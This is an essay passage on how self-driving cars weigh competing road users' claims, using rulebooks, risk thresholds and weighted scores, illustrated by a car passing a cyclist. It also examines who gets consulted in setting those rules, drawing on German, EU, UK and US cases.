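Engineers rank rules more often than they rank people. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the system at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that later became part of Motional. Each rule gives a trajectory a number for how badly it violates some requirement. For a speed limit, they recommend measuring how long the car spends above the limit, not just whether it exceeds it, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

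A rulebook ranks rules by priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it breaks some more important rule less severely. Designers can also give two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, or leave their order unspecified. Weighted sums and strict priority are therefore both special cases of a rulebook, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains.

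Censi and his co-authors tested two rule orders on a car that had to get past a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left plenty of room. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. These are the two ways of passing the cyclist. Neither order makes the car wait, because both rank getting past the obstacle first. That is sensible for a parked vehicle that may never move, but a company could not simply reuse either order for a cyclist.

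Another test shows how a rulebook can favour the company by putting avoiding blame ahead of reducing the speed of a collision. The researchers simulated two vehicles appearing suddenly in front of the car, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved to where it had more room to brake. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, although the impact would be faster.

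At the time, nuTonomy's working software had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, sorted into about a dozen priority groups. They thought every priority below human safety was open to discussion, and argued that nations should settle the important ones after public debate because "it should not be up to engineers".

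But the paper also suggests learning the minimum clearance from data, so that the car can adapt to the local driving culture. Regulators might then rank clearance very high, while local drivers in effect set the minimum distance. On a road where drivers usually pass cyclists closely, the car could also pass them closely and still obey the rulebook.

### How much risk is low enough?

A strict order has the further problem that a tiny improvement in the top rule overrides everything below it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by adding thresholds. If $\rho$ is the risk that a trajectory will violate a rule and $\gamma$ is the acceptable level, the trajectory's score on that rule is

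$$\max\{\rho - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

Any two trajectories below the threshold tie, and the next rule decides between them. A similar threshold would change the cyclist-first order. If a score of 7 is good enough for the cyclist, waiting and crossing tie on her claim. The car then waits if the oncoming driver is second in the order, and crosses if the occupant is.

Wongpiromsarn works through an example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement. Some may step out, and more will if the car slows, because they take this as an invitation to cross. Wongpiromsarn makes up the probabilities for the example and measures the harm of a collision as the square of the car's speed on impact.

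| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Average harm | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 0.1% | 0.225 | A 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable |
| Slows gently | 1% | 1.75 | Only the worst possible collision matters, and a harm of 175 is acceptable but 225 is not |
| Brakes hard and stops | 2% | 0 | A 0.1% chance is too high, and the car may not move a metre out of its lane |
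| Keeps going, one metre further over | 0.1% | 0 | A 0.1% chance is too high, and the car may move a metre out of its lane |

Each option is best under some choice of thresholds, even though the order of the rules never changes, so a regulator who fixed the priorities but left the thresholds to companies would leave much of the decision with them. Slowing gently, which a careful driver might do, has the highest average harm here, but only because it is assumed to make someone ten times as likely to step out. A company should check that assumption before relying on it.

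The example also lacks a rule against hitting other vehicles. Its four rules cover collisions with pedestrians, lane keeping, traffic flow and passengers' comfort, so moving over violates only the lane-keeping rule. Yet Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road. In this example, only the lane-keeping rule would protect the driver of the oncoming car.

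The best order of rules may also depend on what the vehicle is for. Chang and colleagues, who adjusted rule orders to fit people's choices, note that an ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Passengers in an ordinary taxi would need a strong reason to claim the same priority.

### Mixing principles

Some planners combine several of these rules. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes one designed to share risk fairly among road users. Its five principles are to keep total risk low, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and limit the risk anyone has to accept.

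A simpler mixture shows what has to be settled in such a planner. It adds *k* times an option's lowest score to its total score. Staying behind gets 21 + 4*k* and squeezing past gets 23 + 3*k*, so the car squeezes past if *k* is less than 2 and waits if it is more. The formula includes both concern for total benefit and concern for the worst-off, but the value of *k* determines which prevails when they conflict.

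According to *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), Kirchmair and Paulo objected that planners of this kind don't make clear how their designers chose the principles or how conflicts between them are resolved. The objection is fair, but publishing *k* would answer only part of it, because the designers would still have to explain why *k* should be 3 rather than 1.

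Evans and colleagues developed Ethical Valence Theory, which treats road users as having claims of different strengths on the car's behaviour. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, summarize the model as balancing harm and uncertainty across several ethical profiles. One possible profile would serve the occupant as long as nobody else's score fell below a limit. With a limit of 3 the car squeezes past the cyclist, and with a limit of 5 it waits. Designers can use profiles to compare moral positions without first agreeing on one, but they have to pick a profile before the car drives.

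Rakow and her colleagues suggest that a car may not have to honour every value in every decision. They give the example of putting the environment ahead of efficient driving for more than half of the distance. By the same logic, a fleet could wait behind the cyclist in six encounters out of ten and squeeze past in the other four. This might be a fair way to distribute delays, since a regular passenger would experience both outcomes. But it is a poor way to distribute danger, because a cyclist whom the car frightens gains nothing when it later waits for a different cyclist.

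### The Delft method

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the interviews with 18 experts, wanted a method that would show whose reasons a trajectory serves. They score each trajectory $T$ as

$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i \sum_b \alpha_{ib}\,F_{ib}(T)$$

$F_{ib}$ is how well the trajectory satisfies reason *b* of party *i*, from 0 to 1. $\alpha_{ib}$ is the weight party *i* gives to that reason, and $w_i$ is the weight the designers give to party *i*. $B(w)$ is a balance term, which equals 1 when the parties have equal weights and falls to 0 when one of them has no weight.

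One simulation placed a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The parties were a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. The car could follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and following scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured following. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly changed which option scored highest.

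Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the researchers turned each reason into a number. The policymaker's score falls by a factor of $e^{-0.2d}$ when the car is *d* metres over the line, so it is still 0.82 at one metre. The driver's score falls by a factor of $e^{-0.2t}$ after *t* seconds beyond the driver's patience, so it is only 0.14 after ten extra seconds. The cyclist's comfort falls at the same rate when a car follows closely for too long, but passing a metre closer than she would like reduces it by only 18%. These constants therefore penalise waiting more heavily than close passing before anyone has set a weight.

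The balance term depends only on the weights, so once they are fixed, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487.) It therefore can't protect any party by changing which trajectory scores highest. If a party has zero weight, though, every trajectory scores zero and the method recommends none of them. The term can also discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights.

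The method may be more useful in reverse. Suryana and colleagues suggest that an authority could work back from a car's behaviour to the weights that would explain it, without seeing the company's code. In the first table of this section, a company whose car squeezes past the cyclist is acting as if her claim counts for at most 1.5 times as much as anyone else's. A regulator could ask the company to defend that number. The company could dispute the regulator's scores, but those are at least the right thing to argue about.

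### Should owners choose the settings?

The manufacturer of a privately owned car could let the owner set the weights. People already decide how patiently to drive, and an owner may not want to ride in a car that follows someone else's morals. Gogoll and Müller argued in a 2017 paper, *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, that everyone should instead be required to use the same setting.

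The case for a common setting resembles the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found in their crash surveys, but it applies to ordinary delays too. Suppose two owners' cars meet every day where two lanes merge, and each owner can choose a considerate setting or a pushy one. The table shows how many minutes the first owner loses, and the second owner is in the same position.

| First owner's setting | Second owner is considerate | Second owner is pushy |
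|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 1 | 4 |
| Pushy | 0 | 3 |

The first owner saves a minute by choosing the pushy setting, whatever the second owner does. If both reason this way, each loses three minutes, instead of the one minute each would lose if both chose the considerate setting. Both would therefore benefit from a rule requiring the considerate setting.

This argument justifies a binding rule to people who have settings to choose, and the cyclist has none. Owners could agree to make their cars considerate towards each other and still have them all pass her too closely, since she has nothing to offer in exchange. A common setting that protects cyclists needs a different justification, such as the danger that cars impose on them.

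Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which holds that some matters should be up to the individual, whatever the group thinks. They give the example of a phone that blocks nude images because its user objects to them. Sen showed that no method of combining preferences can always respect this condition along with other desirable ones. It still works well as a guide for the phone, which mainly affects its user. For shared systems such as self-driving cars, Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the power to shape or block a decision may come instead from someone's official role or from democratic legitimacy.

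They also separate deciding which options are permissible from choosing among them, which suggests a reasonable way to divide decisions between public rules and owners. The rules could set the minimum room a car must leave a cyclist, and owners could choose freely above that. If the rule required one and a half metres, an owner could have the car leave two. That extra room may also delay other drivers, because the car may have to wait longer for a gap while they queue behind it.

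### Firms that move risk onto other people

A company has commercial reasons to choose weights that favour its customers. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that it should not do so. Under his principle of Fair Risk Distribution, designers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to, such as reducing total harm.

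His main concern is that if richer people get automated vehicles first, and the vehicles prioritize their occupants, poorer people in ordinary cars will bear more of the danger. He imagines that occupants of the new cars have 70% fewer accidents, and that when the two kinds of car collide, people in ordinary cars die five times as often. He would object to this even if everyone were safer than before, as long as another design could prevent as much harm and share the benefit more evenly.

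Berkey accepts that people who make the roads safer by switching to a safer car would earn extra protection if everyone could afford to switch. In the real world, he argues, people shouldn't be at greater risk because they can't afford the safer car. Robotaxis weaken this concern somewhat, since people can ride in one without buying it. Berkey anticipated this but expected taxi rides to cost more than running an ordinary car for some time.

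Pedestrians and cyclists have a stronger claim than car occupants. They put other people in little danger, while occupants endanger others for their own benefit, so Berkey thinks it plausible that occupants should bear more of the risk.

Berkey's principles can conflict in ordinary traffic. For example, a car driving in the middle of its lane, with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, might expose its occupant and the cyclist to 2 units of risk each. Moving towards the cyclist would lower the occupant's risk to 1 and raise hers to 2.5. The total would fall from 4 to 3.5, which counts in favour of moving over. But the cyclist did not create the danger from the truck, and Berkey's remarks about cyclists count against increasing her risk to protect the occupant. He does not say how large that exception is. If the cyclist's risk rose to 4 instead, the total would rise to 5, and a company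 could not defend moving the car over under either principle.

Berkey's practical conclusion is weaker than his principle. He holds that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because customers would buy such cars anyway. This excuses most of the industry once a single firm breaks the duty. It also assumes that buyers will insist on such cars. Berkey relies for this on the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, which are weak evidence of what people would buy. He would prefer a law against programming cars this way, and his argument supports a law better than it supports leaving the matter to firms, since a law would remove the advantage of going first.

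### Combining views and combining theories

A law still needs content, and one popular suggestion is to take it from public opinion. Baum and Slavkovik warn that this mixes up different tasks. Social aggregation combines what different people think the car should do. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on the decision itself, such as danger, delay and legality, into one judgement. They add a further kind for uncertainty, including uncertainty about which moral theory is right. If a designer gives theory *v* a probability *p(v)* of being correct, the expected moral value of option *a* is

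$$u(a) = \sum_v p(v)\,v(a)$$

(Their full version also covers uncertainty about the facts.)

The difference can change what the car does. Suppose 55 people out of 100 believe that the car should maximise the average score in the cyclist example, and 45 believe that it should maximise the lowest. In a vote, the car squeezes past by 55 to 45. Now suppose that a single designer is 55% confident in the first theory and 45% in the second. Waiting has an average score of 7 and a lowest score of 4, while squeezing past has 7.67 and 3. The expected values are

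$$0.55 \times 7 + 0.45 \times 4 = 5.65 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.55 \times 7.67 + 0.45 \times 3 \approx 5.57$$

so the designer's car waits. The vote counts only which option each theory favours. The designer's sum also counts by how much, and it assumes that a point means the same under both theories, which is as hard to establish for theories as it is for people.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude, as Seth Baum does, that a company can't avoid moral judgement by asking the public. They don't reject consultation, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let others challenge them.

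### Rules that everyone could accept

In another tradition, known as public reason and associated with John Rawls, the test is whether a rule can be justified to the people who must live under it. On this view, a majority's wishes are not enough to justify a policy that binds everyone. The policy's supporters should be able to offer reasons that people with different moral and religious beliefs could all accept. This approach suits Himmelreich's description of automated driving as a political problem.

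Favouring a cyclist because she has no car body to protect her would pass this test, since a motorist can accept that reason whatever he thinks about cycling, but favouring her because cycling is a better way to live would not. A company also could not justify its cars passing her closely by telling her that its passengers pay and she doesn't. It could tell an occupant that he has to wait two minutes because the alternative would frighten and endanger someone, and he might accept that reason while still wishing he were on time.

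A critic could say that the test is too weak, because both adding up and maximin can pass it. Adding up counts everybody's interests, and maximin protects people from the worst losses. Reasonable people defend both, and they will also disagree about the weights and thresholds. The test is more useful for excluding rules, such as one that leaves out the oncoming driver. Where several rules remain, someone with public authority has to choose among them, and the people who lose can fairly ask to see the weights and for a chance to change them later.

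## How the people consulted are chosen

The people who set the weights and thresholds in a car's software usually consult others first. Cyclists don't elect delegates, so whoever runs the consultation decides which cyclists to hear from, if any. Developers, ministers and researchers have all made these choices, with quite different results.

### A developer's staff and its riders

The people who build a self-driving car have the most influence over how it drives. Engineers and managers set its targets, test drivers report rides that felt wrong, and passengers rate their trips. They all have a say because the company hired them or sold them a ride.

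Test riders are good at noticing some problems, such as harsh braking, but they may not notice that a cyclist flinched. Suppose a fleet starts passing cyclists more closely, and passes a cyclist on 5,000 of its next 100,000 trips. If the app asks every passenger for a rating and half reply, the company receives 50,000 ratings. If one in 100 of the cyclists finds the complaints page and complains, it receives 50 complaints. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that hardly anyone minded the change.

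Many of a company's employees presumably cycle, and the company could pay other cyclists to ride on a test track while its cars pass them. But the company would still choose the cyclists and decide what to do with their answers.

### Two expert commissions

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and it reported the following year. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and computing, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and the head of the national federation of consumer organisations. No pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation had a seat.

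The German commission's 20 rules still protect people outside the car rather well. Under the rules, authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, the software may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. People who help create traffic risks may not sacrifice people who don't, so a car couldn't save its passenger by hitting someone on the pavement. The commission also achieved more than most consultations do, because Germany wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its traffic law in 2021.

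Those last two rules are about crashes, a subject on which lawyers and philosophers had the most to offer. The commission did not settle how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, a question a cycling organisation would probably have raised.

The European Commission's expert group, which reported in 2020, also had 14 members, most of them academics. Jean-François Bonnefon, who had led the crash surveys, chaired it. The group made 20 recommendations, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023, *Self-driving but guided by people*). It said that self-driving vehicles should do less harm than conventional driving, and that regulators should think carefully about when a car may break a traffic rule. It also recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is needed to give them the same protection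 as other road users.

That comes closer to everyday driving. The academics knew the research on vulnerable road users, so those users were included, though indirectly. But a minister who appoints a commission can often guess what its members will say, and may choose them for that reason.

### Whom British ministers must consult

Under section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the Secretary of State must consult "such representative organisations as the Secretary of State thinks ..." when preparing the principles. These must include organisations that appear to represent the businesses involved, road users and the cause of road safety. The principles take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

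The duty is fairly loose. Drivers are road users, so a minister might meet it by consulting a motoring club, a manufacturer and a safety charity, without consulting any cyclists. The list does not mention disabled people, children, local councils or people who drive for a living.

In practice the government consulted more widely than it had to. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that ministers were seeking views from the three required kinds of organisation. The Department for Transport also invited any member of the public to respond, and said they needed no technical expertise.

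When a consultation is open to anyone, the people consulted are those who have time to reply. The 2025 call for evidence that preceded the draft had 39 questions, and the Department for Transport received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations.

| Kind of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Insurers, trade bodies, vehicle operators, and vehicle or technology companies | 27 |
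| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional organisations | 10 |
| Local government and highway authorities | 5 |
| Legal organisations | 5 |
| Emergency services and other public bodies | 4 |
| Others | 3 |
| Disability groups, academic bodies, local representative groups and vehicle suppliers | 0 |

Someone may have spoken for these groups even though their counts are zero. A professor could have replied as an individual, and some road user groups have disabled members. Most of the 51 respondents who answered a question about groups that discrimination law protects questioned whether the cars would detect everyone properly, including wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and small children. About 85% of the 59 who answered another question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The draft now has a principle on safety for all road users and another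 that names children, older adults and disabled people.

Disabled pedestrians may therefore have gained some protection through other people's replies, but that is different from having a say. One respondent likewise argued that disabled people need to be involved in designing these services from the start.

Organisations that reply to a consultation also have to choose whom to consult. According to its *Response to Department for Transport*, the accident prevention charity RoSPA consulted its own road safety committee and a working group on automated vehicles before replying. PACTS, which advises Parliament on transport safety, held a meeting on the draft in July 2026 with people from government, universities, industry, insurers, local authorities and road safety organisations. Several people at that meeting might have represented a cyclist without any of them having spoken to her.

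### Three weeks in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton

A government can also recruit people who would never answer a call for evidence. In 2022 the Department for Transport hired a research firm, Thinks Insight & Strategy, to work with University College London and Aurrigo, which makes self-driving vehicles. The department's report, *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), describes their work in rural Alnwick, urban Manchester and the town of Taunton, which were chosen because little or no consultation had taken place there before.

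The main group had 177 people. Another 64 came from groups that recruiters often miss, including people aged 12 to 17, people over 65, disabled people, members of ethnic minorities and people who seldom go online. Over three weeks they attended workshops, rode in a self-driving vehicle and filled in surveys. The researchers also surveyed other people who took a ride, nearby residents, and 4,027 people across the country for comparison.

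Fewer than one in ten workshop participants opposed self-driving vehicles in principle at the start. Participants wanted a gradual introduction, beginning with shared and public transport, and public ownership to keep fares affordable. People in Alnwick and Taunton thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while people in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside. The researchers' explanation was that people found it hard to imagine the vehicles on familiar streets, though some participants may have preferred them to start somewhere else.

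The participants started out more optimistic about technology than the other groups surveyed, so their support probably overstates support among the wider public. They were also influenced by what they learned, most of all by how many collisions involve human error. After hearing this, they generally took it for granted that the vehicles could make roads safer.

That figure can't show how many collisions software would prevent. The official share for Britain in 2020 was 88%, or 88 in every 100 collisions. If software prevented half of those 88 but caused 20 new collisions, the total would fall to 76. If it prevented a quarter and caused 25, the total would rise to 103. A critic of the technology might have pointed this out if given ten minutes in the same workshop.

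The project was partly meant to show how to explain safety and how riding in a vehicle changes people's views. The department also wanted to increase public awareness, which is an awkward goal to combine with listening. Participants had no power to decide anything, and the 2026 draft principles cover how the vehicles drive, not who owns them. The 84 people in the 2026 workshops considered a narrower question, what makes a driver careful and competent, and their answers affected the draft more clearly.

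### Asking citizens instead of customers

Most surveys about self-driving cars treat people as possible users. *Driverless Futures* (Stilgoe, 2025) describes one that asked people, as citizens, how they wanted transport to develop. The researchers surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021 and 1,890 in the United States early in 2022, along with 80 experts.

Someone who cycles everywhere may say no when asked whether she would ride in a driverless taxi, and a market researcher would count her as an unlikely customer. But she could still give a relevant opinion if asked whether a company should need permission to run those taxis on her street. The later British surveys by DG Cities included both kinds of question.

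Stilgoe and his team took their survey questions from more than 50 interviews with experts and a series of public discussions, so members of the public had some influence over what the survey covered, which is rare. However, no decision depended on the respondents' answers.

The table compares the routes.

| Route | Who chose the people | Who took part | Who was missing or scarce | What they could change |
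|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and riders | The company | Engineers, managers, test drivers, passengers | People outside the car | Staff: the software. Passengers: only what staff accept |
| German commission, 2017 | Transport minister | 14 experts, some from car makers | Pedestrians' and cyclists' organisations | Recommendations, one of which became law |
| European group, 2020 | European Commission | 14 experts, mostly academics | Road users without specialist knowledge | Recommendations |
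| British call for evidence, 2025 | Respondents chose themselves | 65 organisations, 15 individuals | Disability and local groups | The draft, if ministers agreed |
| Great Self-Driving Exploration, 2022 | Researchers hired by the government | 241 people in workshops | Children under 12, people wary of technology | Nothing directly |
| Driverless Futures, 2021–22 | University researchers | 6,750 members of the public | Small groups, too few to study separately | Nothing directly |

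The people with the most power over the car's driving came from the narrowest group, and the broadest groups had almost no power.

### Ethical goal functions

Nick Reed, a transport researcher who served on the European group, has proposed a way to give the public more influence. He and his colleagues argue that software can't work out ethical values, so it needs an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of how society expects the vehicle to behave. They took the idea from Aliman and Kester and added that the function should have democratic legitimacy. Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023) describes a version in which regulators would govern the functions, and the communities where the vehicles operate would decide their content through inclusive deliberation.

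Reed and colleagues tried out the early steps with a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about a self-driving city bus. They proposed eight kinds of ethical value and asked people to rank them. Safety, legality and trust came out on top, and cost came last. They also found broad support for several "red lines":

- introducing the vehicles should make the roads safer
- the law that governs them should be clear
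- saving time or money should never justify a risk
- the vehicles should protect all road users equally
- operators may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, openly and within privacy law

The researchers, not the public, chose the bus, the eight values and the survey statements. That is hard to avoid, since 2,000 people can't write a questionnaire together, but the choice of vehicle probably affected the answers. It is easier to agree that a bus should never take risks to save time than to say the same of a taxi taking you to the airport.

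Turning the red lines into numbers is harder. Any moving bus takes some risk to save time. Suppose a mile at *v* miles per hour takes 60/*v* minutes, and the danger grows with the square of the speed. If *k* converts danger into minutes, the software should minimise

$$J(v) = \frac{60}{v} + k v^2$$

The best speed is then

$$v = \left(\frac{30}{k}\right)^{1/3}$$

The bus travels at 20 mph when *k* is 0.00375 and at 10 mph when *k* is eight times as large. For the bus to take no risk at all to save time, *k* would have to be infinite, and the bus would never move. The participants can't have meant that, so someone has to choose a finite *k* for them.

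"Protect all road users equally" also has several meanings. In a hypothetical city, people in vehicles travel 80 million miles a year and suffer 80 injuries, while cyclists travel 10 million miles and suffer 20. Engineers offer three settings.

| Setting | Injuries in vehicles | Injuries to cyclists | Total | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | Each group's injuries halve |
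| B | 64 | 8 | 72 | Each group has the same risk per mile |
| C | 24 | 18 | 42 | Each injury counts the same, so the lowest total wins |

A regulator could defend any of the three as what the workshops asked for. Cyclists do best under B and worst under C, so whoever translates the sentence has more influence over the outcome than the people who approved it.

Reed and colleagues suggest using simulations to set such numbers. Participants would watch vehicles behave in various ways and report whether each behaviour was acceptable. This is better than asking about words, but the regulator must still decide how many people have to be satisfied if, for example, 55% of viewers accept a one-metre gap beside a cyclist and 80% accept one and a half metres. The answers may also depend on whether viewers watch from the bus or from the bicycle.

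Someone must be able to revise the numbers too, because people don't always give consistent answers. Workshop participants strongly favoured vehicles that always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents preferred a vehicle that broke a rule if obeying it would cause a crash with injuries. Reed and colleagues think some differences may reflect how people understood the scenario, and recommend more research. A regulator who had adopted the workshop's answer would need a way to change it, and cyclists and passengers would need a way to ask for the change.

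Bringing participants back after the engineers have finished would be a sensible addition. They could see how the bus drives under settings A, B and C, and say which one they had in mind. This would cost more than a single round of workshops, but it would show whether the numbers match what people meant.

The proposal also has the slightly uncomfortable aim of using consultation to help the technology win over most people, so that it isn't "scuppered by a minority of vocal opponents". Reed and colleagues do reject the idea that the public is merely an obstacle. But in many cities cyclists are a minority, and some are vocal because they face the most danger, so a regulator shouldn't judge the process by how few people still object.

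### What companies know

Any of these procedures needs help from the industry, because outsiders can't tell what the sensors miss or how long the brakes take to stop the car. But companies that supply these facts can also influence the decision. The Department for Transport rejected a standard above careful and competent driving partly because nobody had defined one, a point made particularly by industry respondents. They may well be right, but a cycling charity that wanted a higher standard would have needed engineers and driving data to write its own definition.

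If companies were excluded, everyone else would have to guess about the technology. It would be better to treat companies as witnesses who supply evidence and answer questions but don't draft the options or vote on them. The organiser could also pay for road user groups to hire their own engineers, and let critics choose some of the speakers. Participants in the Great Self-Driving Exploration found the expert videos reassuring because the experts seemed credible, which is a good reason to be careful about who picks the experts.

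The people who run consultations are also a fairly small group. According to the insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026), Reed's firm and DG Cities helped deliver the government's workshops on careful and competent driving. The two had already worked together on the bus study. Experience is useful, but if the government keeps hiring the same people, it will probably keep asking similar questions.

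### People the recruiters miss

Random sampling seems to solve the problem of who gets invited, but it doesn't work well for small groups. The Driverless Futures researchers split their respondents into five groups for some topics, or about 970 British people in each if the groups were equal. Suppose 2% of the population uses a wheelchair. Each group would then contain about 19 wheelchair users. For a sample of *n* people who are evenly divided, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

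$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for all 970 people surveyed, but about 22 for the 19 wheelchair users among them. The survey could measure British opinion quite precisely and still show almost nothing about what wheelchair users think.

Researchers therefore have to recruit extra people from such groups, as the Great Self-Driving Exploration did. Its minimum age was 12, though, which excluded younger children, who also cross roads. Disabled people's needs also differ. A blind pedestrian needs to hear the car, a slow walker needs it to wait, and a passenger in a wheelchair needs a ramp and someone to secure the chair. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence pointed to research identifying 66 roles that drivers perform for passengers, 21 of which are hard to fulfil with no driver or attendant on board.

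### Picking the panel that gives the right answer

The omissions so far could all be accidental, but Seth Baum (2024) considers deliberate ones in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits the person doing it. This definition includes teaching ethics, so he does not think all manipulation is bad.

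Designers can manipulate each of the three decisions that Baum identified in his earlier work. They can give standing only to their allies, measure people's values with loaded questions or a restricted list of answers, and combine the answers in a way that favours the result they want, as gerrymandering does with votes. A taxi company that wanted its cars to squeeze past cyclists could ask people whether a car should "hold up traffic" behind a cyclist, and leave out the option of waiting for a safe place to overtake.

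The last method needs no misleading question. Suppose three neighbourhoods, each with 100 residents, vote on whether the cars should squeeze past or wait.

| Neighbourhood | Squeeze past | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 40 |
| Centre | 60 | 40 |
| South | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 130 | 170 |

Waiting wins if the company counts residents, and squeezing past wins if it counts neighbourhoods. Both methods have respectable precedents in politics.

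Baum's most useful observation is that designers can choose an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. A company could consult its riders, all residents, everyone who used a certain road last month, or a panel of safety experts, and give a decent argument for each. If each group has a 30% chance of giving the answer the company wants, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the four does so is

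$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

Real groups overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a company that consulted all four groups privately and published only one of the consultations would have a good chance of getting the result it wanted, and an outsider reading the published report would find nothing wrong with it.

Organizers can make manipulation harder by announcing the group, the questions and the counting rule before anyone answers, and then publishing every result. They could also have an independent body choose the participants. Neither step settles which group should be consulted. Baum argues that a standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from society's combined values, because the manipulation affects what those values turn out to be. Someone has to argue for the standard directly, for instance by saying that people the cars put at risk should be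 on the panel whatever their likely opinions.

### San Diego asks for a say

When Waymo applied to expand its service in California in 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a state regulator, was responsible for deciding. In a letter of 14 August, the CPUC (2026) recorded protests from San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi advisory committee, along with 29 supportive responses. CPUC staff also had Waymo supply more information about how it would prevent children from riding alone and keep riders safe during service disruptions. A second, shorter comment period drew eight responses and no protests.

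Waymo replied that both protests sought local regulation and that no other local agency in the expanded territory had objected. It listed public officials, business groups and non-profit organisations among its supporters.

The tally of 29 to 2 is weak evidence of what San Diegans wanted, because a letter from a transport agency that carries passengers all over the city counts the same as one from a small business group. The protesters weren't neutral either, since robotaxis may take customers from buses, trams and taxis. Waymo's point about the other agencies was fair at the time, but on 14 September, after the regulator had answered Waymo's request, the city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026).

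The resolution also called for robotaxis to keep out of bike lanes, according to Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. A city knows more than a state about this kind of detail. But San Diego can't impose the requirement, because California cities can't approve, refuse or tailor the services on their streets, as Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. Local transport officials were still asking for more control in November, after a ban on Waymo using the state's freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

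Denver has even less influence. A 2017 Colorado law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles or requiring companies to share data, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo runs 60 cars there under a state permit for "luxury limousines", because the regulator had no application form for driverless cars, and the company certified its own safety by ticking a box. City officials reported only four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault, but said that one car drove into a farmers' market after someone moved a road closure sign. Council members worried that no state law requires wheelchair access.

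States have good reasons not to let each city set its own standard for safe driving. A car that crosses a dozen city boundaries in an hour can't easily follow a dozen sets of rules, and a city might ban robotaxis mainly to protect its own buses. A city council can also neglect cyclists as easily as a state can. But these are weak reasons to stop a city from keeping the cars out of a bike lane or closing a street for a market.

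A reasonable division would leave approval and safety standards with the state, and give cities authority over particular streets and a right to the data. Cities should probably get the data first, because officials who don't know where the cars frighten people can't say what they want the cars to do differently. Denver's police, for example, are only now setting up a way to track incidents that aren't crimes.
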